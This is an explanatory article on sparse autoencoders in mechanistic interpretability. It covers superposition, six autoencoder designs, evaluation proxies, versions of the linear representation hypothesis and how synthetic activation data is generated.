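# The linear representation hypothesis and synthetic data for testing sparse autoencoders

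## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why test it on artificial data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Most work with SAEs assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each property of its input as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Nobody has a list of the properties that a real language model represents, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. They therefore also train SAEs on artificial data that they build from directions they already know.

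### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers, called the token's activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 entries. Later layers work only from these vectors, so the vectors must contain whatever the model has extracted from the text so far.

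A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The obvious place to look for features is in single neurons. A neuron is one entry of the vector at a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Some neurons match a recognisable property, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites an older example from a vision model, a neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated properties like these polysemantic.

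*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. In this account, every feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a coefficient for the feature's strength. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but if a small overlap is tolerable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Each neuron would then take part in many features and look polysemantic.

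Reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an effect called interference. This interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features share a single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, and each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A positive *h* signals feature 1 and a negative *h* signals feature 2. The reading fails only when both features fire and cancel, which happens with probability *p*². For *p* = 0.01, that is one sample in 10,000. If *h* were reserved for feature 1, feature 2 would be missed in one sample in 100.

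Elhage and colleagues observed the same tradeoff in trained networks. They gave a tiny network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

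Polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence that a real model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also trained models with so few active neurons that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They traced this to the training loss. With one on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token, the average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. The cause of polysemanticity is therefore less settled than the remedy. Looking for directions instead of neurons is the remedy for both superposition and rotated features, but not for polysemanticity caused by the training loss.

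### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding a large set of directions such that every data vector is a sum of just a few of them is an old problem with the name of sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is a cheap approximate solution. It turns an activation *a* with *D* entries into a longer vector *f* with *L* entries, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from *f*:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

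$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of *f* are the latents. The encoder (the upper formula) first subtracts a fixed offset *b*_dec from the activation. It then uses each row of *W*_enc to score how far the remainder points in the direction that row's latent responds to, and adds *b*_enc to the scores. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the latents with nonzero scores fire. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's value by that latent's column of *W*_dec, adds up the results, and adds the offset back. This sum has the same form as the sum of feature directions that superposition assumes, so the columns of *W*_dec are the autoencoder's candidates for the features' directions, and the entries of *f* are its estimates of the features' coefficients.

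Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial data, write it in a general form that covers most designs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(f) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate copies, and 𝒮 penalises activity among the latents, with weight λ. Some designs omit 𝒮 because σ already enforces sparsity. The two aims conflict because a copy made from fewer latents is usually less accurate. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per sample.

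Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. One latent fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. No neuron was similarly specific to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

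The encoder is deliberately simple, consisting of a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Finding exactly which few directions make up a given vector is computationally intractable. Iterative methods approximate the answer better, but Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler encoder partly because it scales to billions of samples. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot access.

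The auxiliary term ℒ_aux is meant to reduce the number of latents that stop firing during training. A latent that never fires gets no signal to improve. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and found that up to 90% of latents died if they did nothing to prevent it. They set the encoder's initial weights to the transpose of the decoder's and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones. With both changes, 7% of latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million. Bricken's group had instead reset dead latents at intervals, pointing them at data that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

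### Six designs

Most variants of the sparse autoencoder differ in the rule that determines which latents fire. The original design, which Bricken's and Cunningham's groups used, takes σ to be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalises the sum of the latents' values, their L1 norm. This penalty depends on the size of a latent's value as well as on whether it fires, so it biases the values downward, an effect called shrinkage. For a single latent with the right direction and a true coefficient *c*, the value that minimises (*c* − *f*)² + λ*f* is *f* = *c* − λ/2, which is too low by λ/2.

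TopK, designed by Gao and colleagues, drops the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest latents for each sample and sets the others to zero, so the experimenter chooses L0 directly and no penalty shrinks the remaining values.

With a fixed *k*, an uninformative token uses as many latents as a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the *n* × *k* largest latent values across a batch of *n* samples. Each sample still uses *k* latents on average, but on the small language model GPT-2 the number ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

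JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, learned in training. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) motivates this by noting that a latent's score is often slightly above zero when its feature is absent. ReLU lets these false positives through, and lowering the bias to remove them also makes the scores too small when the feature is present. JumpReLU sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty is the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, so training uses an estimate based on scores close to the threshold. The experimenter has to tune λ to reach a desired L0.

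In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a latent for "comma" can include the "punctuation mark" direction in its own direction. This saves one active latent, but it leaves the general "punctuation mark" latent inactive on commas. Matryoshka autoencoders, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), discourage this by ordering the latents and training several nested prefixes (the first *m*₁, the first *m*₂, and so on up to all of them) to each reconstruct the activation without the remaining latents. The loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors. Early latents therefore have to cover general properties, because at least one reconstruction uses only them.

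The Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced, has no separate encoder and picks its latents one after another. At each step it takes the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto the residual, the part of the activation not yet explained, and subtracts that projection:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w^\top r_t)\,w, \qquad r_0 = a$$

Here *w* is the unit vector in the direction of the selected latent. The remainder is perpendicular to *w*, so the next selection responds to what the last one missed. The method was meant to find features that a single linear reading of the activation cannot isolate. It is also the kind of step-by-step search that Bricken's group had feared would be too strong.

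### Judging an autoencoder without knowing the answer

These designs differ in how well they reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but that measure can't settle which is best. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could cover the whole space with directions and reconstruct any activation perfectly from just one of them, without having learned anything about the features. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the dictionary should match the "ground truth network features", but these are unknown, so researchers use proxies.

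Reconstruction error is the easiest proxy to compute. A second proxy, downstream loss, replaces the activation with its reconstruction in the running model and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. The result depends heavily on what it is compared against. When Gao and colleagues put their 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting the activation to zero. But GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

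Automated description tests whether latents are understandable. Cunningham and colleagues used a version in which a language model writes a description of a latent from texts on which it fires, then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A description that is too broad can still score well. Gao's group cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where "stop" in general counted as a good explanation.

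Probing tests whether some latent tracks a property the researcher chose in advance. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for the latent that best predicted the answer to each. This takes little compute, but it assumes that the model's features resemble the researcher's list. They also measured ablation sparsity, which is whether removing one latent changes only a few of the model's output scores. Other tests, often bundled into benchmarks, check whether editing a few latents changes one concept without affecting others.

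The proxies are noisy, and an autoencoder can score well on them without finding the right directions. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders while holding some of the weights at, or close to, their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated description and 0.69 on probing with a single latent, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The remaining weights did learn, so the comparison does not show that training is useless. But the scores hardly dropped even though the directions had barely moved, so a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right ones. Autoencoders with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones on a different test, which required controlling a specific behaviour of GPT-2 through a few latents.

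With artificial data, the experimenter knows which features the autoencoder should find. The experimenter fixes a set of directions, one for each feature, and uses a random process to decide which features are present in each sample and how strongly. Each sample is the sum of the directions for its features, each scaled by its strength. The autoencoder is trained only on these sums, and the experimenter can then compare the directions it learned, and when and how strongly its latents fire, with the true values. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single metric for their language model, and they called toy models with a known answer "crucial to our early progress".

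Those early models were small, whereas the standard dataset of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represents 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with some features nested inside others and some correlated. They describe it as a lower-bound test: an autoencoder that fails on data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where the hypothesis may hold only in part. This argument works only if the artificial data is no harder than real activations in the respects that matter, and the properties of real activations are uncertain. Success is less likely than failure to carry over to language models because, as Shi and colleagues note, it shows only that the autoencoder can recover features from data generated by that process.

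## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

The linear representation hypothesis is, in short, the idea that networks represent features as directions. This idea covers several claims of different strength, and evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others. Sparse autoencoders rely on a strong version, in which a whole activation is a sum of feature directions. The best-known theory concerns a narrower version and applies only at a model's last layer.

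### From word vectors to features

The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that a language model learns for individual words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that these vectors roughly satisfy equations like V("king") − V("man") + V("woman") = V("queen"). The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore nearly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so that vector works as a gender direction.

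How often this holds depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. An analogy test involves completing "a is to b as c is to ..." with the word whose vector is closest to V(b) − V(a) + V(c). GloVe's reported accuracy on such tests was 75%, but it fell below 30% on a larger benchmark called BATS.

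Similar findings came from the inner layers of networks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, trace this work to Alain and Bengio, who studied vision models in 2016 using linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of an activation's entries with a threshold. Probes on deeper layers were better at detecting whether an image contained, say, a cat.

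Elhage and colleagues turned these observations into a general claim in 2022, and the name "linear representation hypothesis" spread from there. Lee and colleagues count five papers that had used the phrase by the end of that year, a few of them on unrelated subjects, and 612 by December 2025.

Elhage's group split the claim into two parts. Decomposability means that an activation breaks up into features, each of which a person can understand without knowing the values of the others. Linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction. They gave three reasons to expect linearity. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match, so it naturally outputs a graded amount along one direction. Second, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linear feature in a single step, while a non-linear feature would take several layers to extract.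 Third, separate directions may help a network generalise from fewer examples.

Toy Models of Superposition describes three possible definitions of a feature and is tentative about which is right. The first counts any function of the input, which would include mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which leaves out anything a network discovers before people do, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. The paper favors the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it calls this definition slightly circular. The choice matters because, as the paper notes, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

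### The strong and the weak version

The short form also leaves open how many features it covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak reading, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, since finding many linear features is little evidence about the features nobody has looked at. When readers questioned him, he later explained that by "well supported" he meant only that people can often find a linear direction that a network uses to represent something.

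The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak version is consistent with these, but it is not enough for a sparse autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the entire activation, including any part that isn't a sum of feature directions. Because that part adds to the reconstruction error, training will use latents to reconstruct it, and those latents need not correspond to anything the model represents. Sparse autoencoders therefore need something close to the strong version to hold, at least for the features that account for most of the activation.

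Smith also pointed out that linearity and interpretability are independent. A network could represent everything as directions that no human can understand, or represent understandable features in a format more complicated than a direction.

### Three precise versions for the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three different meanings of "linear representation" in use and worked out how they relate. Their theory concerns the last step of a language model, where it turns the context *x* into a vector λ(*x*) and compares it with a vector γ(*y*) for every token *y* in its vocabulary:

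$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays the same. A concept such as male⇒female comes with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed to both French and Russian at once.

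The three meanings are as follows.

- **Subspace:** the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point in the same direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe on the context vector gives the probability of the concept's value.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the context vector changes this concept in the output and leaves separable concepts alone.

The second follows from the first in one line. When the probabilities of "queen" and "king" are divided, the normalising constants cancel:

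$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the subspace version holds, the difference on the right is a positive multiple of the same gender direction for every pair. The log odds therefore equal the inner product of the context vector with that direction, multiplied by a scale that depends on the pair.

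Intervening on a concept requires a different vector. A vector added to raise the odds of "queen" over "king" must have a positive dot product with the gender direction. To leave the language of the output unchanged, it must also have a dot product of zero with the English⇒French direction, and the same applies to every other separable concept. If the gender and language directions have a nonzero dot product, adding the gender direction would also shift the language. The directions for reading and writing a concept therefore generally differ. A sparse autoencoder also has both kinds of direction, with the reading directions in the rows of its encoder and the writing directions in the columns of its decoder.

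### The causal inner product

Training does not fix the angles between such directions, which makes it hard to compare them by angle. Suppose that gender is the direction (1, 0) and language the direction (0, 1) in a model with two dimensions. If we replace every token vector (*p*, *q*) by (*p* + *q*, *q*) and every context vector (*a*, *b*) by (*a*, *b* − *a*), the dot products between contexts and tokens stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the concept directions are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the angle between them has dropped from 90 to 45 degrees. More generally, applying any invertible matrix *A* to the token vectors and its inverse transpose to the context vectors preserves the predictions but can change the angles.

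Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles, such as the ordinary dot product) that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They call such an inner product causal. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, a causal inner product makes each concept's reading and writing directions coincide. A direction found from word pairs then also serves as a probe and as a steering vector, which unites the three versions of the hypothesis.

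To estimate the rule, they assume that learning one concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary gives no information about a separable concept. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the choice without settling it, and they take the simplest remaining option:

$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma'$$

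Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The effect is the same as stretching the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction (whitening) and then using ordinary angles.

They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts that include verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translations. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from its other pairs and measured how well the pair lined up with it. The pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words for every concept except thing⇒part.

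To steer the model, they added increasing multiples of the male⇒female writing direction to its representations of contexts such as "Long live the", which it would otherwise continue with "king". The most likely next word became "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" barely changed, so steering had changed gender without changing capitalisation.

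### Perpendicular concepts and random ones

Park's group also reported that most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, as the theory predicts. This is much weaker evidence than the steering result. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) examined a follow-up paper that applies the same transformation to hierarchies such as mammal and animal. They repeated its tests with emotions and with "concepts" made of random, unrelated words. The nonsense concepts were also perpendicular, as were joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in roughly opposite directions.

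This is because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors in *n* dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/*n*. The Gemma model used in the experiments has *n* = 2048, so a typical cosine between random directions is about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02. A commenter on the post added that whitening brings directions even closer to perpendicular.

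Park replied in the comments to the post that the plot for joy and sadness had left out the direction for joy, and that the cosine between the two directions was 0.22 when both were estimated. He also agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and added some. When his group shuffled the token vectors among the words and estimated parent and child concepts from separate data, the perpendicularity disappeared, but it remained for the real vectors. The critics, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, still hold in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, presented at ICLR in 2025, that random data gives similar results.

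The new baselines address part of the objection for hierarchies. A cosine near zero is still uninformative by itself, because two arbitrary directions would also have a cosine near zero. In the data on 27 concepts, the cosines that are not near zero are more informative. The ten concepts related to verbs overlap with one another, as do the four language pairs, and random directions would not overlap in this way.

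### The version that sparse autoencoders use

Park's group state that their theory does not address the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers usually train sparse autoencoders. This is because the derivation above uses the softmax formula, which links activations to output tokens only at the last layer. The theory also relies on counterfactual pairs, which some features lack. Anthropic's researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in a model called Claude 3 Sonnet, but the bridge has no opposite to pair it with. Park et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, drop the need for opposites, cover features such as "is an animal", and examine more than 900 concepts in two models, but their theory still applies only to the last layer.

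Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that use the hypothesis as a methodological assumption, to justify probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. In the case of sparse autoencoders, the assumption is an additive claim about middle layers. With *d*ᵢ for the direction of feature *i*, *c*ᵢ for its coefficient and *b* for a constant offset, an activation is

$$a = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

This equation alone does not rule out any activation, because any *n* linearly independent directions can be combined to produce any activation with *n* entries. The hypothesis therefore depends on further assumptions about the directions and coefficients.

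| Assumption | What it says | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per feature | The same vector *d*ᵢ represents feature *i* in every activation | The hypothesis |
| Addition | Features that are present together contribute a sum | The hypothesis, as Elhage's group define it |
| Coefficient as intensity | *c*ᵢ grows with the feature's strength and is zero when the feature is absent | Partly the hypothesis; most autoencoders also require *c*ᵢ ≥ 0 |
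| Few active features | Most coefficients are zero in any one activation | Superposition and sparse autoencoder work |
| Nearly perpendicular directions | Different features overlap only slightly | Superposition and sparse autoencoder work |

Even the claim in the first row is stronger than linearity alone, because a feature could occupy a plane and still be linear in the sense that a linear map can isolate that plane.

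If an activation is a sum of feature directions, it represents an unordered collection of features. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this a "bag of features" and doubt that it is a complete account, since most computer programs need richer data structures than bags. For example, the sum of the directions for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" is the same for a red circle beside a blue square as for a blue circle beside a red square. A separate feature for "red circle" would distinguish the two and keep the representation additive, but the number of features would then grow with the number of combinations.

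The third assumption changes how a two-sided concept is represented. In Park's account, male⇒female is one direction and the sign matters. An autoencoder whose latents can't be negative must either treat "male" and "female" as two features or use the offset *b* for one and a single latent for the other.

Sparsity, the fourth assumption, gives an autoencoder a chance of finding particular directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that mixing the directions with any invertible matrix and applying the inverse to the coefficients gives exactly the same activations. A mixture of many features would usually have many nonzero coefficients, so a preference for sparse coefficients rules out most of these alternatives, but it does not guarantee that only the true directions are left.

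Sparsity also determines how many features fit. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which people tend to conflate. Linear representation means that the activation is a linear function of the features, as in the additive formula. Linear accessibility means that a linear function of the activation recovers the features. Suppose there are *m* possible features, of which at most *k* are active at once. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse vectors from few measurements, show that on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough if the decoder may be non-linear. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, and that on the order of *k*² log *m* are enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with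 a non-linear decoder and nearly quadruples them with a linear one.

The number of features can still be exponential in the number of dimensions, which supports the idea of superposition. But the gap matters for sparse autoencoders because their encoders are nearly linear. Activations could fit the additive formula exactly and still contain too many features for such an encoder to recover, even if a more sophisticated algorithm could recover them. Garg's group extended their results to decoders with a bias and an activation function, which have the same form as a sparse autoencoder's encoder.

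The last assumption is easy to satisfy in principle because, as Golechha and Nandi noted, directions drawn at random are nearly perpendicular. The features of a trained model may not look random in this respect. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports correlations between feature directions that closely match patterns in how people rate the meanings of words. These correlations also predicted the side effects of steering, which are the changes in other features when an experimenter adjusts one. If this holds widely, feature directions in real models overlap systematically and pose a harder problem for an autoencoder than random directions would.

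### Evidence from middle layers

Theory may be lacking for middle layers, but there are many experiments. An early one tested whether a small GPT model trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello nevertheless represented the state of the board in its activations. As Lee and colleagues recount, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when trained to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% when trained to tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

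The two results are consistent. Let *m* be +1 for a piece of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A piece is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. If the activation contains *m* and *t* as separate directions, it contains all the information about colour, but no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product. The first probe alone would have suggested a non-linear representation of the board, but the experimenters found a linear one by redefining the feature as whether a piece belongs to the player to move.

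Some features stay non-linear for a different reason. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied factual relations such as country and capital, building on earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues. That work took the activation *s* of the subject ("France") at a middle layer and the activation *o* at the last layer from which the model produces the object ("Paris"). It tested whether a single map *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b* could approximate the many non-linear steps between the two for every subject in the relation. The map worked in over 80% of cases for countries and their largest cities, but in less than 30% for stars and their constellations.

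Merullo's group suspected that the difference came from how often the facts appear in the training text. They calculated *W* and *b* from the model's derivatives at eight examples of each relation. They then tested the map by using it to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar. The share of successful edits is the causality score. For two OLMo models, whose training data is public, they also counted how often each subject and object occurred together in about 2 trillion tokens of text.

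The score correlated strongly with the count (*r* = 0.82). The average score passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, about 2,000 times for GPT-J, a model of similar size, and about 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Whether those occurrences came early or late in training made little difference in the OLMo models. Star names and constellations, which occurred together about 21 times on average, had a causality score of only 44%, although the larger OLMo model answered 84% of the questions about them correctly. The model must have recalled many of these facts in a way the linear map doesn't capture.

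This result is a correlation across two dozen relations, and models also recall frequent facts best, so frequency may not be the direct cause. "Linear" here means that a linear map connects two activations, not that a feature has a direction, as in the additive formula. Still, the result makes the strong version less plausible for rare facts. That is a problem for sparse autoencoders, because rare and specific features are among those their users most want to find.

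Lee and colleagues observe that the theory's proofs concern the last layer, while probes and steering usually work best around the middle of a network. In one study of a 28-layer model, covering traits such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, both worked best at layer 15. Several of the known non-linear features, however, appeared at the last layer. There is no accepted explanation for this pattern.

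### Can the hypothesis be falsified?

Lee and colleagues question whether the hypothesis, as most papers use it, is a scientific hypothesis. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, but the weak version claims only that some features are linear, so finding a non-linear feature doesn't refute it. Evidence from one model also may not carry over to the models that replace it. Smith similarly wrote that the feature hypothesis was often left vague, which makes it hard to disprove, and that experiments to test linearity in isolation are difficult to design.

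Their remedy is to make the claim about one feature at a time. A claim has to name the model *M*, the location *l* in the model, the feature *f* and the distribution *D* of inputs. It also needs a loss function ℓ that measures the error and a tolerance ε. Writing *a*ₗ(*x*) for the activation at *l* and *y*(*x*) for the feature's true value, the feature is linearly represented if some *W* and *b* satisfy

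$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W a_l(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

If the loss is the error rate and ε is 0.05, the condition is met when some linear probe reaches at least 95% accuracy on *D*. In the Othello experiment, "mine or yours" meets the condition, but "black or white" appears not to, based on the probes used. GloVe's analogies show that whether the condition is met can depend on the dataset.

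This condition covers only what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation, meaning that the activation contains the feature in linear form. It is a separate claim that later layers use this representation to produce the output. Testing that claim requires changing the activation and checking that the output changes accordingly, as Park's group did with "king" and "queen". Even an accurate probe can't establish use. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing, since a non-linear probe may still recover it.

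The definition suits probes better than sparse autoencoders. It requires a feature that someone has specified and labelled in advance, whereas people train autoencoders to find features nobody has listed. Lee and colleagues allow a latent's own value to serve as the feature, but that makes the test nearly circular. The encoder already computes the latent from a linear function of the activation, so a linear probe for it will almost always succeed. Testing features one at a time also doesn't show whether their sum accounts for the whole activation.

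### Which representations count as the same?

Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. This difference matters for Park's example of two models that make identical predictions but have different angles between features. If the two models count as having the same representation, then the angle between two features is not a property of that representation.

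The hypothesis has several forms, which differ in how their representation of a feature changes when all activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix *A*. In the displacement form, a feature is a step from one activation to another, and this step is multiplied by *A*. In the decoding form, a feature is a set of probe weights, which are multiplied by the inverse transpose of *A*. Both are stored as lists of *n* numbers, but treating one as the other requires an extra assumption about geometry. In the superposition form, which is the additive formula, each direction *d*ᵢ is multiplied by *A* and the coefficients stay the same. A subspace form covers features with more than one dimension.

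Work on how models refuse harmful requests provides an example. Arditi and colleagues obtained a single vector for refusal by subtracting the average of one set of activations from that of another. In one experiment they added this vector to activations at its original length, which affects the result. In another they removed the activations' component along the vector, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both interventions worked, and Yao's group doesn't dispute either. The group objects to counting both results as evidence about the same "direction", because the first treats it as a vector with a particular length and the second treats it as a line.

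For sparse autoencoders, the extra assumption enters through the loss. If *A* transforms the activations, one can transform the encoder and decoder to match, and every latent keeps the same value. However, the squared reconstruction error generally changes unless *A* preserves lengths, as a rotation does. Sparse autoencoders trained on two models that make identical predictions could therefore learn different dictionaries. This problem is more serious in some parts of the model than in others. Inside an attention layer, the model compares query and key vectors only through their dot products, so in a standard design one can transform the queries and compensate in the keys without affecting any prediction. Angles between features in the queries or keys are therefore not meaningful. This transformation does not change the vector that passes from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to distrust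 angles between features in that vector.

Linearity may be more robust than the angles between features. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes a 2024 theorem about models that agree on the probability of every text. Under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds in all such models or in none of them. When those conditions are met, the probabilities a model assigns determine whether a feature is linear, though they don't determine the angle between two features.

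## How is synthetic activation data generated?

To build activations of the form *a* = *b* + Σ *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, an experimenter needs one direction *d*ᵢ for each feature and a new set of coefficients *c*ᵢ for each sample. The experimenter can get the directions by training a tiny network on artificial features or by drawing them at random. Most tests of sparse autoencoders use random directions, but trained networks are a useful comparison because they show how training arranges the directions when they aren't fixed in advance.

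### Directions that a tiny network learns

Elhage and colleagues started from an imagined large network in which every feature has a neuron to itself. Its activation is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each *x*ᵢ is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compresses *x* into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

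$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column *i* of *W* is the direction for feature *i*, so *h* is a sum of feature directions weighted by the entries of *x*. This makes *h* the synthetic activation. The transpose of the same matrix reads the features back out. Training minimises a weighted squared error,

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance *I*ᵢ sets the cost of an error in feature *i*. One experiment had 20 features, five dimensions and importances of 0.7ⁱ, so each feature mattered 30% less than the one before.

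The main finding was that superposition requires both sparse features and the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it switched to overlapping directions as the features became sparser, as in the smaller five-feature example. The overlaps appeared first among the less important features and eventually among the most important ones too.

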